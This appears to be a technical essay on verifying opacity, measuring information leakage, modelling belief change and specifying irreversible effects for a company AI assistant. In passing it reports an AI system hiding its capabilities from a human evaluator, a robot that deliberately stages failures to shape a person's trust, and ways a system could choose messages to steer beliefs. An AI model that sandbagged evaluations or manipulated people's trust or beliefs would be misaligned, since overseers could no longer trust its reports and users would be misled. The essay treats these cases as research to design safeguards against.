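The standard way to verify current-state opacity is to compute every estimate an observer could have. The verifier starts with the set of possible starting states. For each event the observer might see next, it computes the set of states the system could then be in, and repeats this for each new set until no more appear. The system fails if any set contains only secret states. The email example has four sets: the start, $\{s,u\}$, the state in which the customer has cleared the debt, and the state in which they never owed anything. None of them lies inside $\{s\}$, so the system passes.

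To check the past as well, the verifier has to record which ordinary states could have been mistaken for the secret one. In the algorithm that Balun and Masopust published in 2021, whenever an estimate contains a secret state, the verifier pairs that state with all the ordinary states in the same estimate, then follows both parts of the pair through the same observations. If the second part becomes empty while the first does not, the observer has ruled out all of those ordinary states. In the example, the pair is $(s, \{u\})$. After email $b$, the first part moves to the state in which the customer has cleared the debt, and the second part becomes empty because $u$ never produces $b$. For K-step opacity, the verifier stops after $K$ steps.

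Verification can be slow because a system with $n$ states has $2^n$ sets of states. The 2021 algorithm takes time proportional to $(n+m)2^n$ in the worst case, where $m$ is the number of transitions after invisible events are removed from the model. With 50 states, $2^n$ is more than a quadrillion. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this problem altogether, because verifying opacity is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast general solution.

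Simple systems are not necessarily easier to check. Balun and Masopust proved in 2019 that verifying current-state opacity remains PSPACE-complete for deterministic systems with three events, one of them invisible, even if the system can never return to a state it has left. Ruling out loops altogether puts the problem in an easier class, but it still has no known fast algorithm unless the observer can see only one kind of event. Yin reports that the problem can be harder still for systems built from several interacting components, as companies' software often is. These are worst-case results, and Yin thinks researchers understand much less about how hard typical systems are to check.

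A company assistant has far too many states for anyone to list its estimates, so engineers would have to verify a simplified model. Simplification is especially risky for opacity because of the property's logical form.

### A property of many runs at once

Let $P$ be the function that turns a run into what the observer sees of it. Most opacity checks then take the form

$$\forall s \in L_{\text{secret}}\ \ \exists t \in L_{\text{ordinary}} : P(s) = P(t)$$

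or, in words, for every secret run there is an ordinary run that looks the same.

An auditor can't check that a secret stays secret by reading one log. Whether a run reveals a debt depends on what other circumstances could have produced the same emails, so the auditor has to consider other possible runs too. One log is enough, however, to check whether a run broke the rule that the assistant never emails the customer file to an outsider. Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs to each other *hyperproperties*.

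HyperLTL is a logic for writing hyperproperties down. It extends linear temporal logic, which describes a single run with operators such as "always" and "until", by adding the phrases "for every run" and "there is a run". Zhao and colleagues translated the main opacity notions into it. In shortened notation, their formula for infinite-step opacity is

$$\forall \pi_1 \exists \pi_2 .\ S_\tau(\pi_1) \to \big[N_\tau(\pi_2) \wedge \Box\,(o_{\pi_1} = o_{\pi_2})\big]$$

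Here $\tau$ marks any single moment of a run, and $o$ is what the observer sees. $S_\tau$ and $N_\tau$ mean that the run is in a secret or an ordinary state, respectively, at the marked moment. The left-hand side covers any run $\pi_1$ that is in a secret state at the marked moment. The right-hand side requires another run $\pi_2$ that is in an ordinary state at that moment and looks the same to the observer forever. To get current-state opacity, Zhao and colleagues replace "looks the same forever" with "looks the same until the marked moment". In the email example, the runs with $b$ and $c$ look the same until just after the statement and then differ, so current-state opacity holds but the first formula doesn't.

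The logical form also helps to explain why opacity is hard to verify. In HyperLTL, each switch between "for every run" and "there is a run" can make verification exponentially harder, and opacity has one switch. *Diagnosability*, the property that an observer always finds out about a fault within a finite time, has none, and a verifier can check it in polynomial time. Yin describes diagnosability as a requirement to "always eventually know" and infinite-step opacity as a requirement to "always not know". A company would want both for its assistant, so that outsiders never learn the debts and the company always learns of a leak. Diagnosability would also counter an assistant's incentive to conceal its mistakes.

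Opacity requires an ordinary run that looks the same to an observer, so removing harmless behaviour can destroy opacity. Suppose the company stops sending statements to customers who owe nothing. The text of the statement hasn't changed, but anyone who sees one now knows that the customer is in debt. An update that only makes the assistant do less can therefore break a guarantee proved for the old version.

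Even a sound abstraction may include behaviour that the real system lacks, and this extra behaviour can make a secret look safe when it is not. If the simplified model allows customers who never owed anything to receive email $b$, the model is infinite-step opaque. But if the real software never sends them that email, an outsider who sees it still learns about the debt. Soundness therefore does not guarantee that a proof of opacity holds for the real system, just as it does not for a proof of reversibility.

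### What observers know about the policy and about each other

Whether an ordinary run counts as a possible explanation also depends on what the observer knows about the system's policy. Suppose the company's rules let the assistant send either closing email to any customer, but the assistant has learned to send $b$ only to customers who have just cleared a debt. An outsider who knows only the rules can't rule out $u$ after seeing $b$, but one who knows the policy can. Yin draws the same distinction. The matching ordinary run may be anything the uncontrolled system could do, unless the observer knows how the controller works, in which case it must be something the system still does under control.

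It seems unwise to assume that an observer doesn't know the policy of an AI assistant that talks to thousands of people, because anyone with an account can learn its habits by trying things out. But assuming that the observer knows the policy makes it much harder to design, because the policy determines what the observer can infer, and the designer needs to know what the observer can infer to choose the policy. According to Yin, the existing solutions mostly cover cases in which the controller and the observer see the same things, or one sees strictly more than the other. When each sees something that the other doesn't, it had been an open question for nearly two decades whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists.

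Observers may also talk to each other. The customer might owe 0, 400 or 900 dollars. One outsider sees the customer receive a payment reminder, which rules out 0. Another hears that the customer didn't qualify for a scheme for debts of under 500 dollars, which rules out 400. Neither can work out the amount alone, but together they can tell that it is 900. A proof that covers each outsider separately would not rule out this leak.

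To verify opacity against observers who cooperate, the verifier has to specify what they share. If the two outsiders exchange everything they have seen, the verifier can treat them as one observer. If each reports only whether they are certain, and the group considers the secret known when either is certain, the amount stays secret. Yin groups these cases under *joint opacity*, which has different notions suited to different arrangements. Unless the company knows that the outsiders can't communicate, the cautious choice is to assume that they pool everything.

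### Measuring how much an observer can tell

A system can satisfy all of these definitions and still leave an observer nearly certain of the secret. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with two runs that look identical, one of which passes through the secret state. If the secret run has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the system is opaque, but an observer who guesses that the secret state occurred will be right 99 times out of 100.

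They and Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use a graded measure. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the outcome of each action is random. Let $Z$ be the secret, for instance whether the final state is a secret one, and let $Y$ be everything the observer sees. The *conditional entropy* of the secret given the observations is

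$$H(Z \mid Y) = -\sum_{z,y} P(z,y) \log_2 P(z \mid y)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid Y)$ measures how unsure the observer still is about the secret $Z$, on average, after seeing $Y$. For a yes-or-no secret, it ranges from 0 bits, when the observer is always certain, to 1 bit, when both answers always remain equally likely. The leaked information is how much seeing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty, $H(Z) - H(Z \mid Y)$.

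Conditional entropy and leaked information can differ greatly. In the 0.99 example, the conditional entropy is only 0.08 bits. But if those are the only two runs, an observer who knows the system was already 99 percent sure before seeing anything, so the leaked information is 0. A company that wants to know what its assistant gave away needs the leaked information. The conditional entropy matters more to the customer, who is exposed whether or not the assistant leaked anything. Both papers look for policies that maximise conditional entropy while still doing the task well enough. When the secret is the starting state, this also minimises the leak, because the policy can't affect how likely each starting state was. When the secret is the final state, the policy can also change $H(Z)$, so maximising conditional entropy may not minimise the leak.

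The measure also averages over observations, so it can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose half of all customers are in debt when the statement goes out, and the assistant mixes up the two closing emails one time in ten. After seeing $b$, the outsider is 90 percent sure that the customer was in debt, but never certain. The system is now infinite-step opaque, and the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits.

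For comparison, in a small example from the 2025 paper, an agent waits one step and then moves to one of two places with equal probability. The secret is that it went to the first. Each place has a sensor that reports the agent's arrival half the time. If neither sensor reports, both places remain equally likely, but if one does, the observer knows where the agent went.

| System | Can the observer become certain of the secret? | Conditional entropy | How often the best guess is wrong |
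|---|---|---|---|
| Emails mixed up one time in ten | No | 0.47 bits | 10% |
| Sensor that misses half the arrivals | Yes, in a quarter of runs | 0.50 bits | 25% |

The entropies are almost the same, but only the first system is opaque. The observer of the second system still guesses wrong more often. For the customers' debts, the sensor's pattern is better on average if the harm comes from a lender acting on a strong suspicion, and the mixed-up emails are better if it comes from somebody having proof.

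Shi and colleagues justify their measure partly by Fano's inequality, which links entropy to wrong guesses:

$$P_{\text{error}} \geq \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2(|\mathcal{X}| - 1)}$$

where $X$ is the secret and $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of values it can take. For a four-digit PIN with 10 bits of entropy remaining, the observer's single best guess is wrong at least 68 percent of the time. This form of the inequality is no help with a yes-or-no secret, because the denominator is then 0. Entropy is also symmetric, so it treats certainty that a customer is *not* in debt as just as much of a leak as certainty that they are.

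A customer would probably want a limit on every observation, so that no email ever makes an outsider more than, say, 60 percent sure of the secret. Yin reports that this requirement is often undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every system, because there are infinitely many degrees of belief to search through. It is much easier to limit the overall probability that the system ever reveals the secret completely. In two papers, Shi and colleagues avoid undecidability by fixing the number of steps in advance. Even then, there may be too many possible observation sequences to list, so they estimate the entropy from a sample, which can miss a rare email that reveals the whole secret.

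### Observers and facts outside the model

Each of these guarantees holds only for a specified observer who sees specified things. A proof about an outsider who reads the customer's email doesn't cover a bank clerk who sees the payment, or the operator of a website that the assistant visits with the customer's name in the web address. It may not even cover everything the outsider sees. If the assistant takes longer to reply about customers in debt because it has to consult another database, the delay reveals the debt even though the replies are identical. Most of the basic models record the order of events but not their timing, and for general models with clocks, opacity is undecidable.

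An observation can also become more revealing later. An outsider who receives an encrypted file learns little from it until they get the key. A verifier that treats the file as permanently unreadable will miss this leak. Yin uses the term *Orwellian observation* for models in which future events can change how an observer interprets past ones.

Outside knowledge can also expose the secret. Suppose the assistant sends both kinds of customer the same closing email, so that the outsider can never rule out $u$ from the emails alone. If a friend mentions that the customer had fallen behind on payments, the outsider can rule out $u$. Shi and colleagues contrast opacity in this respect with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published result, such as an average, so that it reveals little about any one person even to someone with other information about them. Differential privacy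 works well for statistics, but a company can't add noise to the balance it reports to a customer.

Most research on opacity also assumes a passive observer, but anyone can ask an assistant questions. An active observer can choose the most revealing questions or tamper with the messages the system relies on. Yin lists opacity against strategic attackers as an open problem, along with opacity against observers who have no model of the system and learn its behavior from data.

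Even a perfect proof of opacity limits only what observers can know, not what they believe. Engineers can enforce opacity by inserting fictitious events or replacing real ones, so that secret and ordinary runs look alike. In the email example, the system could thank customers for clearing debts they never had. The outsider could then no longer tell who had been in debt, but might well assume that everyone thanked had been. The system would still be opaque, because a false belief isn't knowledge, but a lender who heard the rumour might turn down a customer who had never owed anything.

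## Modelling beliefs that can move back

A lender who turns down a customer because of a rumour is acting on a suspicion. Opacity can't capture suspicion because it depends only on which possibilities an observer has ruled out.

Some planning systems represent belief in the same all-or-nothing way. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) represents an observer's belief as the set of states that fit what the observer has seen, and the planner picks actions so that the final set meets a chosen condition. Suppose a message makes someone 60 percent sure of a claim that they had thought 20 percent likely. They still consider both answers possible, so the set is the same and the model records no effect. Most persuasion changes belief by degrees like this, as do most gains and losses of trust. To represent whether such a change can be undone, a world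 model needs degrees of belief and a rule for how they change.

### What a Bayesian observer expects

The standard rule is Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be a claim and $M$ the message that the observer is about to receive, which could turn out to be any of several messages $m$. Averaging the observer's later belief over all of them gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid M)] = \sum_m P(m)\,P(H \mid m) = \sum_m P(H, m) = P(H)$$

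The observer's expected later belief equals their present belief, because if they expected tomorrow's news to make them more confident on average, they would already have reason to be more confident today.

Suppose a customer thinks it 20 percent likely that a payment plan would save them money. An assistant recommends the plan 60 percent of the time if it would save money and 10 percent of the time if it wouldn't. A recommendation raises the customer's belief to 0.6 and silence lowers it to 0.1. The customer expects a recommendation with probability 0.2, so the customer's average belief afterwards is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

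This means no policy can raise a Bayesian observer's average belief, as the observer calculates it, if the observer understands the policy. If the assistant recommended the plan to everyone and customers knew it, they would learn nothing from a recommendation and their belief would stay at 0.2.

An AI system can still predict which way its messages will move people, because the observer's expected later belief is an average over the observer's own uncertainty, and the system may know the answer. In the example, the customer's expected later belief that the plan would save money is 0.40 if it would and 0.15 if it wouldn't. A system that knows the truth can therefore choose topics on which honest messages will move people in the direction it prefers.

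The result also does not cover observers who are wrong about the system. If customers think the assistant recommends the plan selectively when it actually recommends it to everyone, each customer's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

An assistant can influence what people do without changing their average belief, even when they fully understand how it makes recommendations. Suppose customers sign up for a plan once their belief that it suits them reaches 0.5. The plan suits 20 percent of customers, and the assistant recommends it to all of them and to a quarter of the rest. Half of the customers who receive a recommendation are suited to the plan, so their belief rises to exactly 0.5 and they sign up. As a result, 40 percent of customers sign up, twice as many as the plan suits, while the average belief across all customers stays at 0.2.

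The same result limits what an observer can expect of corrections. A customer who gives the recommendation a 0.6 probability of being right expects that probability to stay at 0.6 on average. A system with information that the recommendation was wrong can predict that honest evidence will lower it. If the recommendation was right, honest evidence will raise it on average, and only misleading evidence could reliably restore the customer's earlier doubt.

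### A message and its correction

Undoing a persuasive message is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the message's *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. In a constructed example, the customer initially gives the claim a probability of 0.2, and the assistant's recommendation, which turns out to be mistaken, has a likelihood ratio of 6.

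| Step | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After the message (odds × 6) | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| After an equal and opposite correction (odds ÷ 6) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After the same correction at half weight (odds ÷ √6) | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Weights of evidence add on a logarithmic scale, so giving evidence half its weight means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio. A customer who discounts the correction this way ends up almost halfway between the original belief and the persuaded one. If the assistant makes another such mistake and the customer discounts that correction too, the belief returns to 0.6 even though the assistant corrected both errors. How much weight people give to corrections is an empirical question.

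Even the customer who returns to exactly 0.2 may not be in the same state of mind as before. Two people might both put the chance of saving money at 0.2, one after hearing about five customers, of whom one saved money, and the other after hearing about a hundred, of whom twenty did. If each judges by the share of successes, news of one more success raises the first person's estimate to 0.33 but the second's only to 0.21. The corrected customer also remembers a recommendation and a retraction, and may take the assistant's next message less seriously. A model that stores only the number 0.2 gives all these people the same state, just as the mailbox model gave the same state to an outsider who had read the file and one who hadn't.

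### Planning with an observer's belief in the state

One way to put beliefs into a world model is an *observer-aware Markov decision process* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021). It gives an ordinary decision process a function that turns the observer's history into probabilities, and a reward that can depend on those probabilities. The original version assumes that the observer sees every state and action, but *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends it to an observer who sees only part of what happens.

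The observer in this model works backwards from actions to their causes. The observer assumes that the system usually, but not always, picks the better action:

$$\pi_{\text{obs}}(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ looks in state $s$ for the goal that the observer attributes to the system, and a larger $\tau$ means a more erratic system. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to each new observation. Lepers and colleagues show that the planner can work with pairs $(s,b)$ of a physical state and the observer's belief, without storing the full history.

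Pairing the mailbox's contents with the outsider's belief separates worlds that the mailbox model treated as the same. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking debts of 0, 400 and 900 dollars equally likely. Before the leak, the mailbox is empty and the outsider assigns probability one third to the 900 dollar figure. After the leak and the deletion, the mailbox is empty again, but that probability is 1. A verifier can then check whether any policy leads from one pair back to the other. Beliefs vary continuously, though, so requiring an exact return would usually be too strict.

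The observer in this model watches but never asks questions. The planner has access to everything the observer sees and an exact model of how the observer reasons. Lepers and colleagues consider the access to observations realistic mainly when the observations are predictable. This assumption would fail for a customer who talks the recommendation over with a friend. The model also doesn't restrict which beliefs the system tries to produce. Depending on the reward, the system makes its intentions easy to read or hides them.

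### What beliefs do to people's choices

A designer can also leave beliefs implicit and look at how well people can act. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) uses a value function $V(h,s)$, the total reward that an agent with observation history $h$ can expect from state $s$. The state alone isn't enough to predict this reward when the agent can't see all of the state. An employee who saw the assistant move an invoice will find it at once, while one who didn't will search the old folder, even though the invoice is in the same place for both.

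Klassen and colleagues build this function into a robot's reward. When the robot finishes its task, it receives an extra amount proportional to

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[V(h,s)],\ \mathbb{E}[V(\langle\rangle, s_0)]\big)$$

where $s$ is the final state, $h$ is what the human has observed, and $s_0$ with the empty history $\langle\rangle$ is the starting situation. The expectation covers the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and how they will act. The cap means that the robot gains nothing by making the human better off than at the start, so it has a reason to avoid harm but none to meddle.

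The robot therefore avoids a false belief only if the belief makes the human worse off. Klassen and colleagues point out that the method can't penalise false beliefs as such, and that it has trouble representing a person whose goal is to learn something. In its basic form, the method includes only one human, so it also misses the harm from the leaked customer file. If that human is the outsider, the leak makes them better off. The leak harms the customers, who have observed nothing. To capture that harm, a model would need to evaluate the customers' prospects in an environment that includes the outsider.

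Trust gets a more explicit treatment in robotics. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat it as a hidden number $\theta$ from 1 to 7 that stands in for the whole history of the interaction. In their setting, a robot clears bottles, a can and a wine glass off a table, and a person can step in and take over an object. After each outcome $e$, which is a success, a failure or an intervention, trust changes according to

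$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e \theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

The model's coefficients were estimated from the trust ratings of 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and gave a rating after each step. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more when it was higher. The model both scales and shifts trust after each outcome, so a success after a failure does not necessarily restore the earlier level.

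In later experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the same success raised trust more when it came early in the task, which this equation doesn't capture. They also suggest that separate trust numbers for the robot's different functions might be more accurate than a single one. Adding trust to their model of when people step in improved its fit, but only from a log-likelihood of −156.4 to −153.4 and with more parameters, so the evidence for including trust is weak.

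Chen and colleagues used such a model to compute the best policy for a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The robot reaches for the can first to see whether the person steps in. If the person doesn't, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately drops the bottles, so that the person will take over when it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy's average reward was −1.36, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The person ends up with a more accurate view of the risk to the glass, but through staged failures. (The robot arm couldn't speak, so it couldn't warn the person.) A requirement to undo a change in trust therefore needs to limit the methods as well as set a target.

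### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Loss of trust often involves what people think others believe. A customer may stop using the assistant after hearing that other customers no longer trust it, and the company will replace leaked passwords only if it believes somebody has read them.

*Interactive* models represent other agents' beliefs by including models of those agents in the state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) defines a state as the physical environment and a model of the other agent, which covers what that agent has observed, how it observes and how it acts on its observations. The other agent may have a model of the first, and so on. An agent can't see another's model, and can influence it only by changing the environment in ways the other agent observes, so the framework excludes what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call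 "mind control".

That is a reasonable picture of persuasion. In the model, a powerful system cannot count a leak as reversible on the grounds that it could erase memories, but this is true by assumption, and the assumption may not hold for a real system.

Nesting also takes a lot of computation. If the modeller allows $M$ candidate models at each level and stops at depth $l$, the solution requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary decision problems with hidden states. Ten candidates and three levels give about a thousand problems, each of which is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps. An agent that stops at a given depth can also misjudge one that reasons more deeply.

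People can disagree about what kind of situation they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents this with influence diagrams, which are graphs that link chance events, decisions and payoffs. In its example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system thinks that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to deploy only a weak system. It therefore hides its high capability, and the human, who can see it, refuses to deploy the system. Each acts sensibly given their own beliefs, but the system is mistaken about the test and about what the human believes.

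A correction can fail in the same way. If the customer thinks the assistant is paid to sell a rival plan, they may take "the first plan won't save you money" as another sales pitch. The influence diagrams can represent this misunderstanding, but the modeller has to specify each agent's beliefs, which are hard to find out.

### Logics in which possibilities come back

Logicians have studied how someone can stop believing or knowing a claim. In standard dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change beliefs, an announcement only removes possibilities. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is sure that she locked her office. Bob tells her that the door was open. This removes the only possibility she had left, so in this logic she then believes everything, including that the door was both open and closed.

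The usual repair ranks possibilities by plausibility and has an announcement reorder them. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no such reordering can represent a milder case, in which Alice believes the door is closed, Bob says it *might* be open, and she stops having an opinion. In their own logic, a hedged announcement like Bob's adds possibilities. For anyone who believed the door was closed, it restores every world in the model in which the door is open.

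This can restore too many possibilities. Suppose the outsider already knew that the customer owed either 400 or 900 dollars, and the file then showed it was 900. If the model still contains all three worlds, an announcement that the figure might be wrong brings back 0 as well as 400, so the outsider now knows less than before the leak. Belardinelli and Zhang also note that giving up a belief and then learning it again doesn't generally restore the original model.

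Fernández-Duque, Nepomuceno-Fernández and colleagues (2018) argue in *Forgetting complex propositions* that forgetting needs a different treatment, because there is no natural ranking among possibilities that someone knows to be false. Their operation copies the person's current possibilities and changes the forgotten fact in the copies, so that it is true in some and false in others. A compound fact can be forgotten in more than one way. Someone can stop knowing that a customer owes money *and* has moved house by forgetting either half. The paper therefore counts a statement as true after forgetting only if it holds for every minimal way of forgetting.

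*Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2024) models forgetting as losing the skills needed to tell two worlds apart. This fits a contractor who looks up balances with a company login and can no longer tell one possible balance from another once the company cancels the login. The model doesn't cover balances the contractor remembers.

All of these logics treat a possibility as either open or closed, so none can represent the customer whose belief is stuck at 0.38. An assistant can make a hedged announcement, but it has no legitimate way to make someone forget.

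### Defining belief recoverability

These pieces allow a definition. A change in belief is *recoverable* if some honest correction policy brings the belief within a tolerance of a reference, for every update rule in a stated set:

$$\exists \pi \in \Pi_{\text{honest}}\ \ \forall u \in U:\quad \big|\,b_u^{\pi}(T) - b^{\text{ref}}\,\big| \leq \delta$$

$U$ is the set of update rules, or ways the person might respond to messages. $b_u^{\pi}(T)$ is the belief of a person with rule $u$ after policy $\pi$ has run for $T$ steps, $b^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\delta$ is the tolerance. If the outcome is partly random, the condition should hold with at least a stated probability. The time limit matters because a person may act on the belief before the correction arrives, and changing their mind later would not undo the action.

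The order of the quantifiers also matters. The same policy has to work for every rule in $U$, because the system doesn't know in advance which rule describes the person it is interacting with. This approach follows Dalrymple and colleagues, who check a specification against a set of possible human behaviours. Specifying a set of rules is much less demanding than building an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, which they doubt anyone could do. They think such a model would itself amount to a general AI system.

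Take the customer who has moved from 0.2 to 0.6, and let $U$ contain every rule that gives corrections between half and full weight. If the assistant must choose one correction in advance, it does best with a likelihood ratio of about 13. This leaves customers between 0.10 and 0.29, so the change is recoverable only if the tolerance is at least about 0.1. The assistant does better if it can give a correction with a ratio of 6 and then ask how sure the customer is. A customer who answers 0.38 is giving half weight, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength brings them back to 0.2.

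If $U$ also contains someone who ignores corrections, no policy can reverse the change for everyone in $U$, so the change counts as irrecoverable. Making $U$ too large therefore classifies every persuasive message as irreversible, while making it too small gives a guarantee that fails for real people. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier robotics research that compared assuming people with low trust ignore the robot's advice with assuming they do the opposite. The assumption affected the robot's policy, and the robot sometimes manipulated people in ways that harmed cooperation in the long run.

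Requiring honesty excludes such methods, as well as "correcting" an outsider by giving them a false figure. The requirement is hard to make precise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that to verify that a system never says what it believes to be harmful, one must extract its beliefs, which is difficult for opaque models, and that a rule against lying raises similar problems. Honesty also has to cover what the system leaves out, because a list of true statements can mislead if it omits all the contrary evidence.

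The definition sensibly classifies a leaked secret as irrecoverable, because no honest policy reliably restores an outsider's ignorance. An outsider who is certain of the customer's debt has infinite odds, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them infinite. Even an outsider who is 95 percent sure will, on average, become surer as honest evidence comes in, since the figure is true.

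*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) treats trust as a hidden state and describes how to plan a robot's movements to meet a specification in a logic that can refer to probabilities over hidden states. A designer could use such a logic to express requirements of this kind, for example that the system eventually becomes 90 percent confident that the person's trust is close to the reference.

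### Which belief to return to

The definition doesn't specify the reference belief, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The obvious candidates are the person's earlier belief, the belief they would have had without the AI system, and the belief of an informed person who has seen the relevant evidence and had time to weigh it. The constructed cases below show how much these can differ.

| Case | Belief now | Earlier belief | Without the AI | Informed person |
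|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells staff that a debt has been paid | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The same, but a bank notice would have told them anyway | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The assistant wrongly persuades a customer that a plan saves money | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| An outsider reads that a customer owes 900 dollars | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The earlier belief is the easiest to establish, because one can ask people before they talk to the system. But using it as the reference counts all learning as damage, and restoring it would mean the staff again think that the debt is unpaid. The belief people would have held without the AI allows for what they would have found out by other means. Nobody can observe it for a single person, although an experiment with a comparison group can estimate it for a population. It can also be false, so if a fraudster would have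 deceived the customer, a system that prevents this has moved the customer away from the reference.

The informed person's belief is the standard that best handles the staff and the customer. By this standard, taking the customer back to 0.2 isn't enough, because someone who understood the plan would put the chance at 0.05. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar way to define harm, based on how "a group of wise humans" would hypothetically judge an outcome. But somebody has to decide what an informed person would believe. A contested question may have no single answer, and if the AI system decides, every successful act of persuasion can count as an improvement.

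The informed person's belief is the wrong reference for secrets. Such a person knows the customer's debt, so the leak would count as moving the outsider closer to the ideal. For secrets, the reference should be what the outsider would have believed without the AI, or what they believed before the leak if nothing else would have revealed the fact. A specification therefore needs different references for claims that a person ought to be able to learn and claims that they ought not to.

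Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, doesn't work well for beliefs either. Once the customer's belief has reached 0.6, saying nothing leaves it there, so correcting it to 0.2 counts as a change of 0.4. If the penalty is the size of the change, the system is penalized for correcting its own mistake.

### Beliefs that nobody can see

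The most serious objection to this approach is that people may not have the kind of beliefs that the formulas require. Klassen and colleagues point out that people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things, whereas in classical epistemic logic they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. People may also be wrong about what they believe. Belardinelli and Zhang describe an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. If a customer tells the assistant 0.2 and then signs up as if the figure were 0.6, it isn't clear which number should be within the tolerance.

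One reply is to infer beliefs from behaviour. The robot in Chen and colleagues' experiments estimated participants' trust from how they responded during the task, without using their questionnaire answers. The function $V(h,s)$ goes further and requires only a distribution over how people might act. But behaviour is also ambiguous, because a customer may sign up for a plan out of impatience while doubting that it saves money.

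Another reply is to learn a model of human belief instead of writing one by hand. Klassen and colleagues suggest asking a sufficiently advanced language model what people would believe in a given situation. This could capture inconsistent beliefs that a tidy logic would rule out, but the guarantee would then depend on a model that is hard to inspect. It would also give the system a better tool for persuasion, since it could predict how people would respond to different messages and choose the most persuasive one.

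Using the set $U$ is more cautious, because it doesn't require anyone to know what a person really believes. $U$ can include people who hold conflicting beliefs, who forget the correction but remember the original message, or who give different answers to differently worded questions. The verifier then checks each of these, and the specification can require that stated belief and behaviour both return to the reference. This makes the guarantee harder to obtain, which seems right when the uncertainty is real. The verifier can't check that $U$ contains the person the assistant is talking to. Only evidence about how people respond to messages and corrections can support that assumption.

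## Specifications for effects that cannot be undone

No specification can require an assistant to undo a leak, because no legitimate action makes the outsider forget. Better planning afterward doesn't help either, because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, the loss from an irreversible action depends on which actions are available, not on the algorithm that chooses among them. A designer can instead limit what the assistant reveals, require that leaked information soon becomes useless, or limit the harm that follows. Some of these rules can be specified without modeling anyone's mind.

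### A list of secrets

The most direct rule names the facts that must stay secret and the people who may know them. Let $L$ be the list, and let $R(\varphi)$ be the set of people allowed to know the fact $\varphi$. The rule is

$$\forall \varphi \in L,\ \forall i \notin R(\varphi):\ \Box\, \neg K_i \varphi$$

or, in words, nobody outside $R(\varphi)$ ever knows $\varphi$. This is close to opacity, and it requires the same representation, a world model that tracks what each observer can rule out. It also has the same gap, since it permits an outsider to be 99 percent sure.

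Checking whether an outgoing message contains a listed item doesn't require engineers to model observers, but it misses anything an outsider can work out. Suppose the assistant tells an outsider in one message that it billed a customer 1,500 dollars, and in another that the customer has paid 600. The outsider now knows that the customer owes 900 dollars, though neither message contains that figure. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this compositional leakage. It also describes leaks in the steps before an answer, such as a search query that reveals whose records the agent is looking for. The formula catches both cases if the model includes the person who receives each message or query.

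The formula doesn't cover secrets that nobody listed. This is a minor problem for customer records, which have a known format, but a serious one for science, where people may recognise that a result is dangerous only after somebody has published it.

### Treating every release as public

A more cautious rule assumes that whatever the assistant releases becomes known to everyone for ever. Let $D_t$ be the set of released facts at time $t$, and $P$ the set of facts cleared for publication. Then

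$$D_{t+1} = \mathrm{Cl}\big(D_t \cup \mathrm{content}(a_t)\big), \qquad D_t \subseteq P \ \text{ for all } t$$

where $\mathrm{content}(a_t)$ is what the assistant's latest action releases and $\mathrm{Cl}$ adds everything that follows from the released facts, such as the debt of 900 dollars. The world model needs only this one growing set. Deleting the emailed customer file doesn't shrink $D_t$, so the model correctly treats the leak as permanent.

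*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) builds a similar assumption into the software that runs AI agents. An effect, such as sending an email or posting to a public channel, counts as irreversible if that software can't restore the earlier state on its own. The software holds other changes, such as file edits, in a buffer until it commits them. A company could treat email the same way by keeping each message in an outbox for ten minutes, so a leak would be reversible until the message left.

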